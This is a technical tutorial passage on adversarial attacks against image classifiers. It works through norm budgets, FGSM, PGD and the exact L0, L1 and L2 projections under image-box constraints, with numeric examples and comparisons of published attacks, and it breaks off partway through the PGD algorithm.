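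Simon-Gabriel and colleagues calculate that vulnerability to L-infinity perturbations grows as $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, rather than in proportion to $n$, the estimate suggested by Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument. The growth is slower because engineers usually initialise a network with smaller weights when a layer has more inputs, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 inputs, so vulnerability would be 7 times as large. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this square-root growth for many standard architectures at initialisation. In their experiments it persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, though stronger regularisation weakened it.

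For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the predicted rise in the loss depends only on the gradient's dual norm, as *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) points out, so images with larger gradients are easier to attack. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust*, turn the same formula around to estimate how far an image is from an error. If $\ell_0$ is the lowest loss at which the model gets the image wrong, the smallest perturbation that causes an error has a size of about

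$$\frac{\ell_0 - L(x,y)}{\|g\|_*}$$

The weak point of this estimate is $\ell_0$, the loss at which the answer changes. With $C$ classes, it can be anywhere from $\log 2$, when two classes share all the probability, to $\log C$, when all classes are equally likely. For ten classes, that range is 0.69 to 2.30. Using the margin instead of the loss removes this uncertainty, because the answer always changes when the margin is zero. The estimate is then the margin divided by the dual norm of the margin's gradient, and it is exact if the margin is linear.

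### A worked example

Suppose a linear classifier has two classes and four inputs, and at some input the margin is 0.9 and its gradient is $(3, -1, 0.5, 0)$. The attacker wants to lower the margin, so every step goes against the gradient. The gradient's L1, L2 and L-infinity norms are 4.5, 3.20 and 3. If input values are not restricted to the valid image range, the smallest perturbations that bring the margin to zero have an L-infinity size of $0.9/4.5 = 0.2$, an L2 size of $0.9/3.20 = 0.281$ and an L1 size of $0.9/3 = 0.3$. Scaling any of these perturbations up slightly causes an error. Under L0, changing one coordinate is enough.

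| Perturbation | Smallest in | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(-0.2,\ 0.2,\ -0.2,\ 0)$ | L-infinity | 0.2 | 0.346 | 0.6 | 3 |
| $(-0.263,\ 0.088,\ -0.044,\ 0)$ | L2 | 0.263 | 0.281 | 0.395 | 3 |
| $(-0.3,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$ | L1 and L0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

The L-infinity perturbation lowers the margin by $0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9$. The L2 perturbation also lowers it by 0.9, of which 0.79 comes from the first coordinate, and the L0 perturbation gets the full 0.9 from that coordinate. Using the wrong rule for any of these budgets makes the perturbation larger than necessary. For example, an attacker with an L2 budget who takes the sign of the gradient needs a perturbation 23 percent longer than one that follows the gradient itself.

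*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses the sign step to construct an adversarial example for any linear classifier, but moves the input exactly twice the distance to the boundary, which reverses the classifier's output. In this example, the step would have an L-infinity size of 0.4 and produce a margin of −0.9.

### What the image box changes

So far the input values haven't mattered. Suppose they are $(0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5)$. The third perturbation in the table is now impossible, because it lowers the first value by 0.3 and that value can fall by only 0.1. A fall of 0.1 reduces the margin by $3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$. The second value can rise by 0.7, which reduces the margin by 0.7, and the third can fall by 0.5, which reduces it by 0.25. Changing the fourth value doesn't reduce the margin.

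Changing a single coordinate cannot remove a margin of 0.9. Moving the first and second values to the edge of the box lowers the margin by 1.0 and causes an error, so the L0 attack now needs two coordinates instead of one. The ranking of the coordinates has also changed, because moving the second value lowers the margin more than twice as much as moving the first, even though the first has the largest gradient entry.

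With the box, the other budgets have to be larger too. In each case the first value goes down to zero, and the remaining reduction of 0.6 has to come from the other values.

| Norm | Smallest size without the box | With the box | Perturbation with the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.2 | 0.4 | $(-0.1,\ 0.4,\ -0.4,\ 0)$ |
| L2 | 0.281 | 0.546 | $(-0.1,\ 0.48,\ -0.24,\ 0)$ |
| L1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | $(-0.1,\ 0.6,\ 0,\ 0)$ |
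| L0 | 1 | 2 | $(-0.1,\ 0.6,\ 0,\ 0)$ |

Under L-infinity, the attacker can compute the ordinary sign step and clip any values that leave the valid range. The result is still the best step, because the limit on each value's change doesn't depend on how much the others change. Under L2, clipping shortens the step and leaves part of the budget unused. In this example, an ordinary L2 step of length 0.546, clipped to the valid range, would leave the margin at about 0.39, even though a successful perturbation of length 0.546 exists within that range.

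### The steepest L1 step

The L1 perturbation in the last table changes two coordinates, although the steepest L1 step without the box changes one. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) proves the general rule for the steepest L1 step within the box. The attacker sorts the values by the size of their gradient entries, largest first, and moves each in turn to the edge of the box until the budget runs out, which may leave the last value partway there.

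This order differs from the L0 order. An L1 budget limits the total amount of change, so the attacker starts with the coordinate that gains most per unit of change, the one with the largest $|g_i|$. An L0 budget limits the number of coordinates changed, so the attacker starts with the one that has the largest total gain, $|g_i|r_i$. In the example, the L1 attacker starts with the first coordinate and the L0 attacker with the second.

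On CIFAR-10, with the reference budget of 12, the unrestricted L1 step would move one colour value by twelve times its range. Croce and Hein calculate that, for random images with independent and uniformly distributed values, a step that keeps every value within its range changes 24.67 values on average. This is close to $2\varepsilon$ because a random value can move by half its range on average before it reaches the limit. Photographs aren't random in this way, and the right number depends on both the image and the gradient.

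Earlier L1 attacks had spread each step over several values for efficiency. SLIDE, an attack by Tramèr and Boneh, changes a fixed share of the values at each step, by default the 1 percent with the largest gradient entries. Maini and colleagues instead changed a random number of values, between 5 and 20, at each step, and found that the randomness helped against gradient masking. They also had to exclude values already at the edge of the box, because otherwise the attack could keep choosing the same value without being able to move it any further.

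To test how much the fixed share of values changed per step matters, Croce and Hein ran SLIDE with five shares, from 0.1 to 10 percent, against twelve CIFAR-10 models. The default of 1 percent, or 31 values, gave the strongest attack on eight models, 3 percent on three and 0.1 percent on one. A bad choice can make a model look far more robust than it is. One model kept 19.7 percent accuracy at the default and 64.4 percent when the share was 10 percent.

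Their own attack, L1-APGD, chooses how many values to change as it runs. It starts with a fifth of all values, then uses two thirds of the number changed in the best perturbation found so far. The average ends up near $2\varepsilon$, although the method doesn't require this. With the same 100 iterations, L1-APGD beat the best of the five SLIDE settings on every model except one of the twelve, which has heavily masked gradients. L1-APGD also differs from SLIDE in other ways, such as how it adjusts the step size, so the number of values changed may not explain the whole improvement.

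### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack takes one steepest step and stops. Under L-infinity, this is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$$

Finlay and colleagues derive the L2 version from the same linear problem. It replaces the sign of the gradient with the normalised gradient, $\nabla_x L / \|\nabla_x L\|_2$.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, FGSM finds exactly the most damaging perturbation in the L-infinity ball. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, and FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent. At the same budget, a shallow softmax classifier for all ten digits reached an error rate of 99.9 percent. That budget is about eight times the one now usual for CIFAR-10, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white,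 and Goodfellow and colleagues report that people can easily read the perturbed digits. They also changed a deep network's classification of an ImageNet photograph with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest change that an 8-bit image can store.

The dual norm also appears in training on these examples. For logistic regression with weights $w$, training on the worst perturbation of every input is the same as subtracting $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ from every margin. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend this to networks, where for small $\varepsilon$, training on an equal mixture of ordinary and perturbed images amounts to adding a penalty of $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\|g\|_*$ to the loss. FGSM training penalises the L1 norm of the gradient, and training with L2 steps penalises its L2 norm. Training on random noise has no comparable effect. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with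 every pixel randomly shifted up or down by $\varepsilon$, and it still misclassified 86.2 percent of FGSM examples, compared with 17.9 percent after FGSM training.

On a deep network, FGSM is limited because it tests only one corner of the L-infinity ball, if no gradient entry is zero, and chooses that corner using the gradient at the centre. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes this as a failure to explore the rest of the ball. Developers still use one-step attacks in fast adversarial training, because running a multi-step attack on every training image would take too much computation. The risk is catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses its robustness to PGD during training while still resisting the one-step attack.

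### What the rules discard

Taking the sign discards the relative magnitudes of the gradient entries, so the gradients $(3, -1, 0.5, 0)$ and $(0.01, -5, 0.2, 0)$ produce the same L-infinity step. In a linear model this step is still the best one within the budget, because each value can move by $\varepsilon$ regardless of how far the others move. In a network the discarded magnitudes may matter, because an entry close to zero can change sign before the step is complete, and the attacker will have moved that value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the wrong direction.

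Normalising the gradient keeps the relative magnitudes and drops the overall scale, so $g$ and $g/10{,}000$ produce the same L2 step. The sign drops the scale as well. This is useful because the scale often reflects the model's confidence more than its vulnerability. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x m$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $m$ is the margin. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9999, the loss gradient is 10,000 times smaller than the margin gradient, but it lies along the same line. Maini and colleagues give the small size of gradients at unperturbed images as the reason for using steepest steps instead of plain gradient steps.

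The disadvantage is that the attacker takes a full-sized step even when the gradient contains no useful information. If a gradient consists only of rounding errors, both rules magnify them to size $\varepsilon$. If it is exactly zero, the sign step doesn't move the image and the L2 rule divides by zero.

### Is the sign necessary?

The sign of the gradient is the best choice for one step in a linear model, but it isn't necessarily the best for several steps in a network. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of updating an L-infinity perturbation over seven steps in *Rethinking PGD Attack*. The first is ordinary PGD, which adds a multiple of the sign and clips the result to the budget. The second adds a multiple of the raw gradient and clips. The third, which they call raw gradient descent (RGD), also adds the raw gradient but keeps the perturbation unclipped between steps.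 It clips only to compute the next gradient and to produce the final image.

The results below were measured after seven steps on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with a budget of 8/255. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Update | Accuracy under attack | Share of values at the limit of $\pm\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| Raw gradient, clipped each time | 44.54% | 59.1% |
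| Raw gradient, unclipped copy (RGD) | 42.88% | 70.6% |

The clipped raw update left many values near zero because their gradient entries were too small to move them far. Yang and colleagues also blame the clipping itself, which erases the differences in magnitude that the raw gradient was supposed to preserve. They support their explanation with a theorem that, for a network with one hidden layer, gives an upper bound on the rise in loss that grows with the change in the perturbation. An upper bound doesn't show that larger changes actually produce larger rises. RGD was the strongest attack even though it pushed fewer values to the limit than PGD, which suggests that pushing more values to the limit isn't the whole explanation.

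The sign of the gradient beat the clipped raw gradient in 15 of 19 combinations of model and budget on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by up to 4.9 percentage points. RGD matched the sign in two combinations and beat it in the other 17, by at most 1.2 points. This gap narrowed with more steps. When Yang and colleagues replaced the first two steps of a 100-step attack from AutoAttack with RGD steps, the measured accuracy of eleven models fell by 0 to 0.33 points.

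With a large enough multiplier, a raw gradient step from the original image overshoots the limit at every value with a nonzero gradient entry, and clipping turns it into the sign step. With a smaller multiplier, only the values with large entries reach the limit, and the others move in proportion to their entries. The raw update therefore has one more number to tune than the sign update, and Yang and colleagues tuned it over a range from 1 to 30,000 and beyond.

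The choice matters more when the attacker computes a perturbation on one network and uses it against another. In ten-step ImageNet attacks with a budget of 8/255, perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121, another ordinary network, 54.5 percent of the time with the sign, 24.3 percent with the clipped raw gradient and 59.4 percent with RGD. Against robust ImageNet models, the clipped raw gradient did slightly better than the sign at that budget and clearly better at 16/255. In white-box evaluations, the sign does almost as well as the alternatives if the attack runs for enough steps.

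## How is a perturbation brought back inside the budget?

An attacker can size a single steepest step to fit the budget, but several steps in a row may add up to more. Under the CIFAR-10 L-infinity budget of 8/255, five steps of 2/255 in the same direction move a value by 10/255. The attacker then has to project the perturbation $v$ onto the norm ball:

$$P(v) = \arg\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta - v\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon$$

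The budget's norm defines the set of allowed perturbations, but the distance to that set is always Euclidean, even if the budget is in L1 or L-infinity.

Each iteration of Maini and colleagues' attacks combines a steepest step with a projection. The two are easy to confuse because both produce a vector that fits the budget. The steepest step needs a gradient, while the projection needs only the perturbation and the budget. The table applies both to the vector $(0.5, -0.3, 0.1, 0)$, treating it as a gradient for the steepest step and as a perturbation for the projection.

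| Budget | Projection | Steepest step |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.2 | $(0.2, -0.2, 0.1, 0)$ | $(0.2, -0.2, 0.2, 0)$ |
| L2, 0.3 | $(0.254, -0.152, 0.051, 0)$ | $(0.254, -0.152, 0.051, 0)$ |
| L1, 0.4 | $(0.3, -0.1, 0, 0)$ | $(0.4, 0, 0, 0)$ |
| L0, one entry | $(0.5, 0, 0, 0)$ | depends on the image box |

The L2 results agree only because the vector is longer than the budget. The projection would leave a shorter vector unchanged, while the steepest step would stretch it to length 0.3.

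### The four formulas

The squared distance is a sum with one term per value, $\sum_i (\delta_i - v_i)^2$. An L-infinity budget limits each value separately, so clipping every value to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ minimises each term and therefore the sum.

Under L2, the triangle inequality gives the answer. Every allowed $\delta$ satisfies

$$\|v - \delta\|_2 \ \geq\ \|v\|_2 - \|\delta\|_2 \ \geq\ \|v\|_2 - \varepsilon$$

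Shrinking $v$ to length $\varepsilon$ without changing its direction achieves this lower bound, so the shrunken vector is the projection.

Under an L0 budget of $k$ entries, the attacker keeps the $k$ entries of the perturbation $v$ with the largest magnitudes and sets the rest to zero. This minimizes the squared distance from $v$, because zeroing an entry adds $v_i^2$ and keeping it adds nothing. If the budget counts pixels, the attacker ranks each pixel by the sum of its squared changes across the three color channels.

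The L1 budget limits a total, so the entries compete with one another. We can separate them by charging a price $\lambda$ for each unit of change:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (\delta_i - v_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\delta_i|$$

For a positive $\delta_i$, setting the derivative to zero gives $\delta_i = v_i - \lambda$, which is positive only if $v_i > \lambda$. Negative entries behave in the same way with the signs reversed, and entries with magnitudes of at most $\lambda$ become zero. The result is called soft thresholding:

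$$\delta_i = \text{sign}(v_i)\,\max(|v_i| - \lambda,\ 0)$$

If $v$ exceeds the budget, the correct penalty rate is the one that makes the magnitudes of the minimiser's entries add up to exactly $\varepsilon$. That minimiser is the projection of $v$, because any closer point within the budget would have no larger penalty, and so a lower total of distance and penalty.

To find $\lambda$, sort the magnitudes so that $\gamma_1 \geq \gamma_2 \geq \dots \geq \gamma_d$. If exactly $j$ entries stay nonzero, their total after thresholding is $\gamma_1 + \dots + \gamma_j - j\lambda$. Setting this equal to the budget gives

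$$\lambda_j = \frac{1}{j}\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{j} \gamma_r - \varepsilon\Big)$$

The correct $j$ is the largest one for which $\gamma_j > \lambda_j$. In the table's example, $\lambda_2 = (0.8 - 0.4)/2 = 0.2$, which is below the second magnitude of 0.3, while $\lambda_3 = 0.167$ is above the third magnitude of 0.1. So only the first two entries stay nonzero, and their magnitudes are each reduced by 0.2.

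Maini and colleagues and *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) both print this algorithm with the same mistake. The last line subtracts the threshold from the sorted magnitudes but attaches the signs of the unsorted entries. For $(0.1, -0.5, 0.3)$ and a budget of 0.4, this would give $(0.3, -0.1, 0)$ instead of $(0, -0.3, 0.1)$. The subtraction has to use the magnitudes in their original order.

| Budget | Projection of $v$ | Time for $d$ values |
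|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | clip each value to $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$ | proportional to $d$ |
| L2 | $v \cdot \min(1,\ \varepsilon/\lVert v\rVert_2)$ | proportional to $d$ |
| L1 | soft thresholding, if $\lVert v\rVert_1 > \varepsilon$ | $d \log d$ with sorting |
| L0 | keep the $k$ largest magnitudes | $d \log d$ with sorting |

The last two rows don't require sorting. An L0 attacker needs only the $k$ largest entries, which a selection algorithm finds in time proportional to $d$. *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) cites a method that does the same for L1, and uses these projections to alter a dataset so that a regression method picks the wrong variables. For an attack on a neural network, avoiding the sort hardly matters, because the gradient takes far more computation than any of these projections.

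### Why the L0 projection may not be unique

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The L1, L2 and L-infinity balls are convex, but the L0 set is not. With $k=1$, the perturbations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both allowed, but their midpoint, $(0.5, 0.5)$, is not because it changes two values.

A closed convex set has only one point nearest to a given $v$. If two points tied for nearest, their midpoint would also be in the set and would be closer to $v$. An L0 budget set is not convex, so the midpoint may be outside it and there may be more than one nearest point. For example, projecting $(0.4, 0.4)$ with $k=1$ gives either $(0.4, 0)$ or $(0, 0.4)$, and both are correct.

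Ties like this are common. If the attacker starts from the unperturbed image and takes one sign step, every value with a nonzero gradient entry moves by the same amount, so all of those entries tie. An implementation must then choose exactly $k$ of them. *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula that keeps every entry whose score is at least the $k$-th largest. With ties, this can keep more than $k$ entries and exceed the budget.

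A small change in a perturbation can also cause a large change in its L0 projection. The perturbations $(0.41, 0.40)$ and $(0.40, 0.41)$ are only 0.014 apart, but with $k=1$ they project to $(0.41, 0)$ and $(0, 0.41)$, which are 0.58 apart. Projection onto a convex set, by contrast, never increases the distance between two points.

### Adding the image box

The perturbed image must also be valid, so each change must lie between $l_i = -x_i$ and $u_i = 1 - x_i$. This range always includes zero because the original image is valid.

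Under L-infinity, the budget and the box are both limits on individual values, so they merge into one interval:

$$\max(-\varepsilon,\ -x_i) \ \leq\ \delta_i \ \leq\ \min(\varepsilon,\ 1-x_i)$$

If a pixel has a value of 0.02 and the budget is 8/255 (about 0.031), the change can range from −0.02 to 0.031. Clipping to this interval gives the exact projection. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that clipping to the budget and then to the valid pixel range, or in the reverse order, gives the same result.

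With an L2 budget, the attacker can rescale the perturbation and then clip it to the box. The result is within both limits because clipping moves the perturbation's values towards zero, which can't lengthen it. Clipping first and then rescaling also works, because shrinking a value towards zero keeps it inside its interval. But neither order is guaranteed to give the nearest allowed point.

Suppose the perturbation is $(3, 4)$, the L2 budget is 1 and the box limits the two changes to 0.2 and 1. Rescaling gives $(0.6, 0.8)$, and clipping reduces this to $(0.2, 0.8)$. Clipping the first entry leaves part of the budget unused, but the second entry stays at 0.8 even though it could be larger.

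| Method | Result | L2 size | Distance from $(3, 4)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale, then clip | $(0.2,\ 0.8)$ | 0.825 | 4.252 |
| Clip, then rescale | $(0.196,\ 0.981)$ | 1 | 4.121 |
| Exact projection | $(0.2,\ 0.980)$ | 1 | 4.118 |

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* reports that clipping first approximates the exact projection much better in practice than rescaling first. However, clipping first doesn't always give the point closer to the original perturbation. For the perturbation $(2, 0.5)$, with an L2 budget of 0.6 and upper limits of 0.5 and 1 on the coordinates, rescaling first gives a point at distance 1.54 from the original, clipping first gives one at 1.58, and the exact projection is at 1.51.

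Clipping first also makes fuller use of the budget. If the clipped perturbation is still too long, rescaling brings it to exactly the budget; otherwise, it is already the exact projection. Rescaling an overlong perturbation first leaves part of the budget unused whenever the later clipping changes anything. On CIFAR-10, the unused part should be small for an evenly spread L2 perturbation, which moves each value by only about 2.3/255 and exceeds the valid pixel range only at nearly black or nearly white values. It can be larger for a perturbation concentrated on a few values.

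### The exact L2 projection

We can derive the exact form with a price again, this time on the squared length. For a price $\lambda \geq 0$, each value minimises

$$(\delta_i - v_i)^2 + \lambda \delta_i^2$$

within its interval. Without the interval, the minimum is at $v_i/(1+\lambda)$. The cost rises steadily on both sides of this point, so if the point lies outside the interval, the best allowed value is the nearer end. The projection is therefore

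$$\delta_i = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{v_i}{1+\lambda},\ l_i,\ u_i\Big)$$

Wang and colleagues derive this formula and explain how to find $\lambda$. If clipping $v$ to the box brings it within the budget, then $\lambda = 0$. Otherwise, the attacker needs the $\lambda$ at which the result has length $\varepsilon$. No entry grows in magnitude as $\lambda$ rises, so the length never increases. The attacker can therefore search by bisection, which repeatedly tests the middle of an interval known to contain $\lambda$ and discards the half that can't contain it.

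The search for $\lambda$ starts with the interval from 0 to $\|v\|_2/\varepsilon - 1$. At the lower end, the perturbation is too long. At the upper end, dividing by $1+\lambda$ rescales $v$ to length $\varepsilon$, and clipping can only shorten it further. In the example, the interval runs from 0 to 4 and $\lambda$ is about 3.08. Dividing $(3, 4)$ by 4.08 gives $(0.735, 0.980)$, and clipping the first entry gives $(0.2, 0.980)$. Ordinary rescaling divides by 5, which leaves the perturbation shorter than $\varepsilon$ once the box has limited the first entry.

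The steepest L2 step within the box has the same form. In the earlier linear example, the gradient of the margin was $(3, -1, 0.5, 0)$ and the smallest successful perturbation within the box was $(-0.1, 0.48, -0.24, 0)$, which is −0.48 times the gradient with the first entry clipped to −0.1.

### L0 with the box

The box changes which entries an L0 attacker should keep. A large entry may overshoot its limit so far that keeping it brings the result hardly any closer to $v$. Croce and Hein, in their 2019 paper on sparse attacks, solve this by comparing two distances for each pixel. Let $v_{ij}$ be the proposed change to channel $j$ of pixel $i$, and let $c_{ij}$ be that change after clipping to the box. Resetting the pixel costs $\sum_j v_{ij}^2$, while keeping it costs $\sum_j (v_{ij} - c_{ij})^2$. Keeping it therefore reduces the squared distance by

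$$\phi_i = \sum_{j=1}^{3} v_{ij}^2 - \sum_{j=1}^{3} (v_{ij} - c_{ij})^2$$

The reductions for different pixels add up, so the exact projection keeps the $k$ pixels with the largest reductions $\phi_i$, at their clipped values, and resets the rest.

Ranking entries by size can fail even with two values. Suppose the perturbation is $(2, 1)$, the upper limits are 0.1 and 1, and $k=1$. The first entry is larger, but keeping it, clipped to 0.1, reduces the squared distance by only $4 - 1.9^2 = 0.39$. Keeping the second reduces it by 1, so the projection is $(0, 1)$.

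Clipping first and then ranking by size works here, but it can fail in other cases. For $(1.5, 0.9)$ with upper limits of 0.4 and 1, the clipped entries are 0.4 and 0.9. Keeping only the first reduces the squared distance by $2.25 - 1.21 = 1.04$, while keeping only the second reduces it by 0.81. The exact projection is therefore $(0.4, 0)$, even though the second change would be more than twice as large. This is the closest allowed point to the proposed perturbation, but it does not necessarily do more damage to the model than $(0, 0.9)$.

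Wang and colleagues rank individual values by the square root of the same reduction, which gives the same order when the budget counts values.

The rule also works when the size of each change is limited. Croce and Hein combine an L0 budget of $k$ pixels with an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$, so the attacker may change only a few pixels, each by a small amount. The L-infinity budget and the box merge into one interval as before, and the attacker uses that interval to calculate $c_{ij}$. The ranking and the final selection stay the same. In a greyscale image, if every proposed change can go equally far before reaching its limit, ranking by size is correct again, because a larger proposed change always gives at least as large a reduction.

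### L1 with the box

For L1, we can restrict each value in the soft-thresholding problem to its interval. The cost for each value still rises steadily on both sides of its minimum, so the answer is to threshold and then clip:

$$\delta_i = \text{clip}\big(\text{sign}(v_i)\max(|v_i|-\lambda,\ 0),\ l_i,\ u_i\big)$$

The threshold $\lambda$ must make the clipped magnitudes add up to $\varepsilon$, or be zero if clipping alone satisfies the budget. Computing the threshold for the L1 ball alone and then clipping gives a different result.

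Suppose the perturbation is $(1.5, 0.8, 0.3)$ and the budget is 1, and the box limits the first value to 0.4 and the others to 1. Without the box, the threshold is 0.65 and the projection is $(0.85, 0.15, 0)$. Clipping this to the box gives $(0.4, 0.15, 0)$, which leaves 45 percent of the budget unused. The exact threshold is 0.25, which gives $(0.4, 0.55, 0.05)$. The lower threshold gives the other two values the budget that the first cannot use.

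Wang and colleagues find the threshold by bisection between 0 and $\max_i |v_i| - \varepsilon/d$. At the upper end, thresholding gives each of the $d$ values a magnitude of at most $\varepsilon/d$, so the total can't exceed the budget. The sign of a negative number should be −1, but their printed formula defines it as 0, which would erase every negative change.

Croce and Hein derive the same projection in *Mind the Box* and find the threshold by sorting. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the total falls in straight segments. The slope changes when a value drops below its box limit or reaches zero, so there are at most $2d$ such points. The algorithm sorts them, finds the segment on which the total equals the budget, and solves one linear equation. Its running time grows as $d \log d$, the same as ordinary L1 projection by sorting, so approximating the projection saves almost no time.

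Earlier L1 attacks, such as SLIDE and the one by Maini and colleagues, approximated the exact projection by projecting onto the L1 ball and then clipping to the box. Croce and Hein prove that the result never has a larger L1 size than the exact projection, and that it is strictly smaller under fairly weak conditions. The attack therefore has difficulty reaching parts of the allowed set.

To measure the effect, Croce and Hein drew random images and perturbations, then added L1 steps of size 12 spread over different numbers of values. When a step changed fewer than about 50 values, the exact projection stayed on the surface of the L1 ball, while the approximation fell far inside it. A step of size 12 spread over SLIDE's default of 31 values moves each by about 0.39, and many pixels can't change that much without leaving their valid range.

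They then ran each attack with both projections against two CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 test images and up to 100 iterations. The exact projection produced higher losses and lower model accuracy in almost all cases. SLIDE and the attack by Maini and colleagues improved slightly, and L1-APGD improved more, especially against a model trained for L2 robustness. Each comparison changed only the projection, so other differences between the attacks can't explain these gains. Two models are a small sample, but the proof gives a reason to expect the exact projection to do better elsewhere too.

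*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) extends the L1 formula by adding a cap $c$ on how far any value may move. It replaces the box limits with $l_i = \max(-c, -x_i)$ and $u_i = \min(c, 1-x_i)$, then thresholds, clips and finds $\lambda$ by bisection. It applies this projection during the attack, not only to the finished perturbation, so that the attack can use the budget blocked by the cap on other values.

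The projection onto an L1 and an L-infinity limit together predates its use in these attacks. *On Computationally Tractable Selection of Experiments in Measurement-Constrained Regression Models* (2016) uses it to choose which measurements to collect for a regression, and shows that the number of bisection steps grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the largest entry to the required precision. If the largest entry is 1 and the threshold must be accurate to one millionth, 20 halvings are enough.

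### The ball and its surface

All the projections so far leave a perturbation alone if it is already within the limits. Projection onto the surface of the ball instead requires the perturbation to have size exactly $\varepsilon$. Under L2, the surface is a sphere, and the two formulas are

$$P_{\text{ball}}(v) = v \cdot \min\Big(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\|v\|_2}\Big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{\text{sphere}}(v) = v \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{\|v\|_2}$$

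With a budget of 0.5, projection onto the ball leaves $(0.03, 0.04)$ unchanged, but projection onto the sphere lengthens it to $(0.3, 0.4)$. Code that mistakenly omits the minimum from the ball formula projects onto the sphere instead.

The sphere isn't convex, since the midpoint of two opposite points on it is the centre, which isn't on the sphere. The centre is the unperturbed image, and it has no unique projection because every point on the sphere is equally far from it. An attack that starts there therefore has to take a step before projecting.

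The shortest way to move a perturbation from inside an L-infinity ball to its surface is to increase the magnitude of the largest entry to $\varepsilon$ and leave the rest alone, rather than stretch the whole perturbation. With a budget of 0.03, $(0.02, 0.01)$ becomes $(0.03, 0.01)$. Under L1, the shortest way is to add the same amount to every magnitude instead of stretching, so a perturbation that changed a few values now changes all of them.

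If the margin is linear and there is no box constraint, the most damaging perturbation lies on the surface of the ball, so restricting the attack to the surface doesn't weaken it. In a network, the loss may be highest inside the ball, where an attack restricted to the surface can't reach. The decoupled direction and norm attack by Rony and colleagues uses a sphere to control the perturbation's size separately from its direction, and changes the radius as it runs.

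Clipping a perturbation to the box after stretching it to length $\varepsilon$ may make it shorter than $\varepsilon$. The exact L2 formula still works if we allow $\lambda$ to be between −1 and 0, which multiplies the perturbation by more than 1 before clipping. But if every changed value reaches its limit before the perturbation has length $\varepsilon$, the attacker has to change other values as well. No solution exists if even the farthest corner of the box is closer than $\varepsilon$.

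### Rounding to 8-bit values

To save the image in an ordinary 8-bit file, an attacker must round every value to a multiple of 1/255, which changes each value by up to 0.5/255. Whether this rounding breaks the budget depends on the norm.

Under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, rounding each value to the nearest step of 1/255 keeps the perturbation within the budget if the original image also came from an 8-bit file. The original value is then a whole number of steps, so the limits eight steps above and below it are too, and rounding can't move a value past them. A budget of 0.03, which Maini and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, is 7.65 steps. A value at that limit rounds to eight steps from the original, or 0.0314, which exceeds the budget.

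Rounding can push a perturbation over an L2 budget, because small increases add up. Moving 2,404 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2.6 steps each gives an L2 size of 0.50. Rounding every change to three steps raises it to 0.58, which is 15 percent over a budget of 0.50. Rounding can't push a perturbation over an L0 budget, because unchanged values are already whole numbers of steps and don't move. It may reduce the number of changed values by erasing changes smaller than half a step.

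These guarantees fail if the program resized the image after loading it, since the original values may then lie between steps.

The attacker can stay within all the budgets by rounding every value towards the original image. No change grows, so none of the norms can increase. However, the smaller perturbation may no longer fool the model.

Rounding is less likely to undo the attack the further the image is past the decision boundary. If the margin is approximately linear with gradient $g$, rounding to the nearest step can raise it by at most $\frac{0.5}{255}\|g\|_1$, one sixteenth of the change that a full sign step of 8/255 produces. A fixed-budget attack that drives the margin well below zero should therefore usually survive rounding. Many of its changes may not need rounding, because a change at the limit of 8/255 is already a whole number of steps.

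Rounding is more likely to undo a minimum-norm attack because the attack looks for an image only just past the decision boundary, where a slight rise in the margin restores the correct answer. If the attack succeeds by moving every value by 0.4 of a step, rounding to the nearest step restores the original image exactly. An attacker who needs a stored image should therefore run the model again after rounding and measure the size of the rounded perturbation.

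## What do repeated steps and projections achieve under L2 and L-infinity budgets?

A single steepest step relies on the gradient at the unperturbed image, but that gradient may no longer give the right direction partway through the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry and colleagues used PGD under L-infinity to test models and to generate examples for adversarial training.

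### The algorithm

The attacker chooses a budget $\varepsilon$, a step size $\alpha$, a number of steps $T$ and a number of runs $R$. For an image $x$ with correct class $y$, the attack then works as follows:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation $\delta$ inside the norm ball, and clip it so that $x+\delta$ is a valid image.
2. Compute the gradient $g = \nabla_x L(x+\delta, y)$.
3. Add a steepest step of size $\alpha$ to $\delta$.
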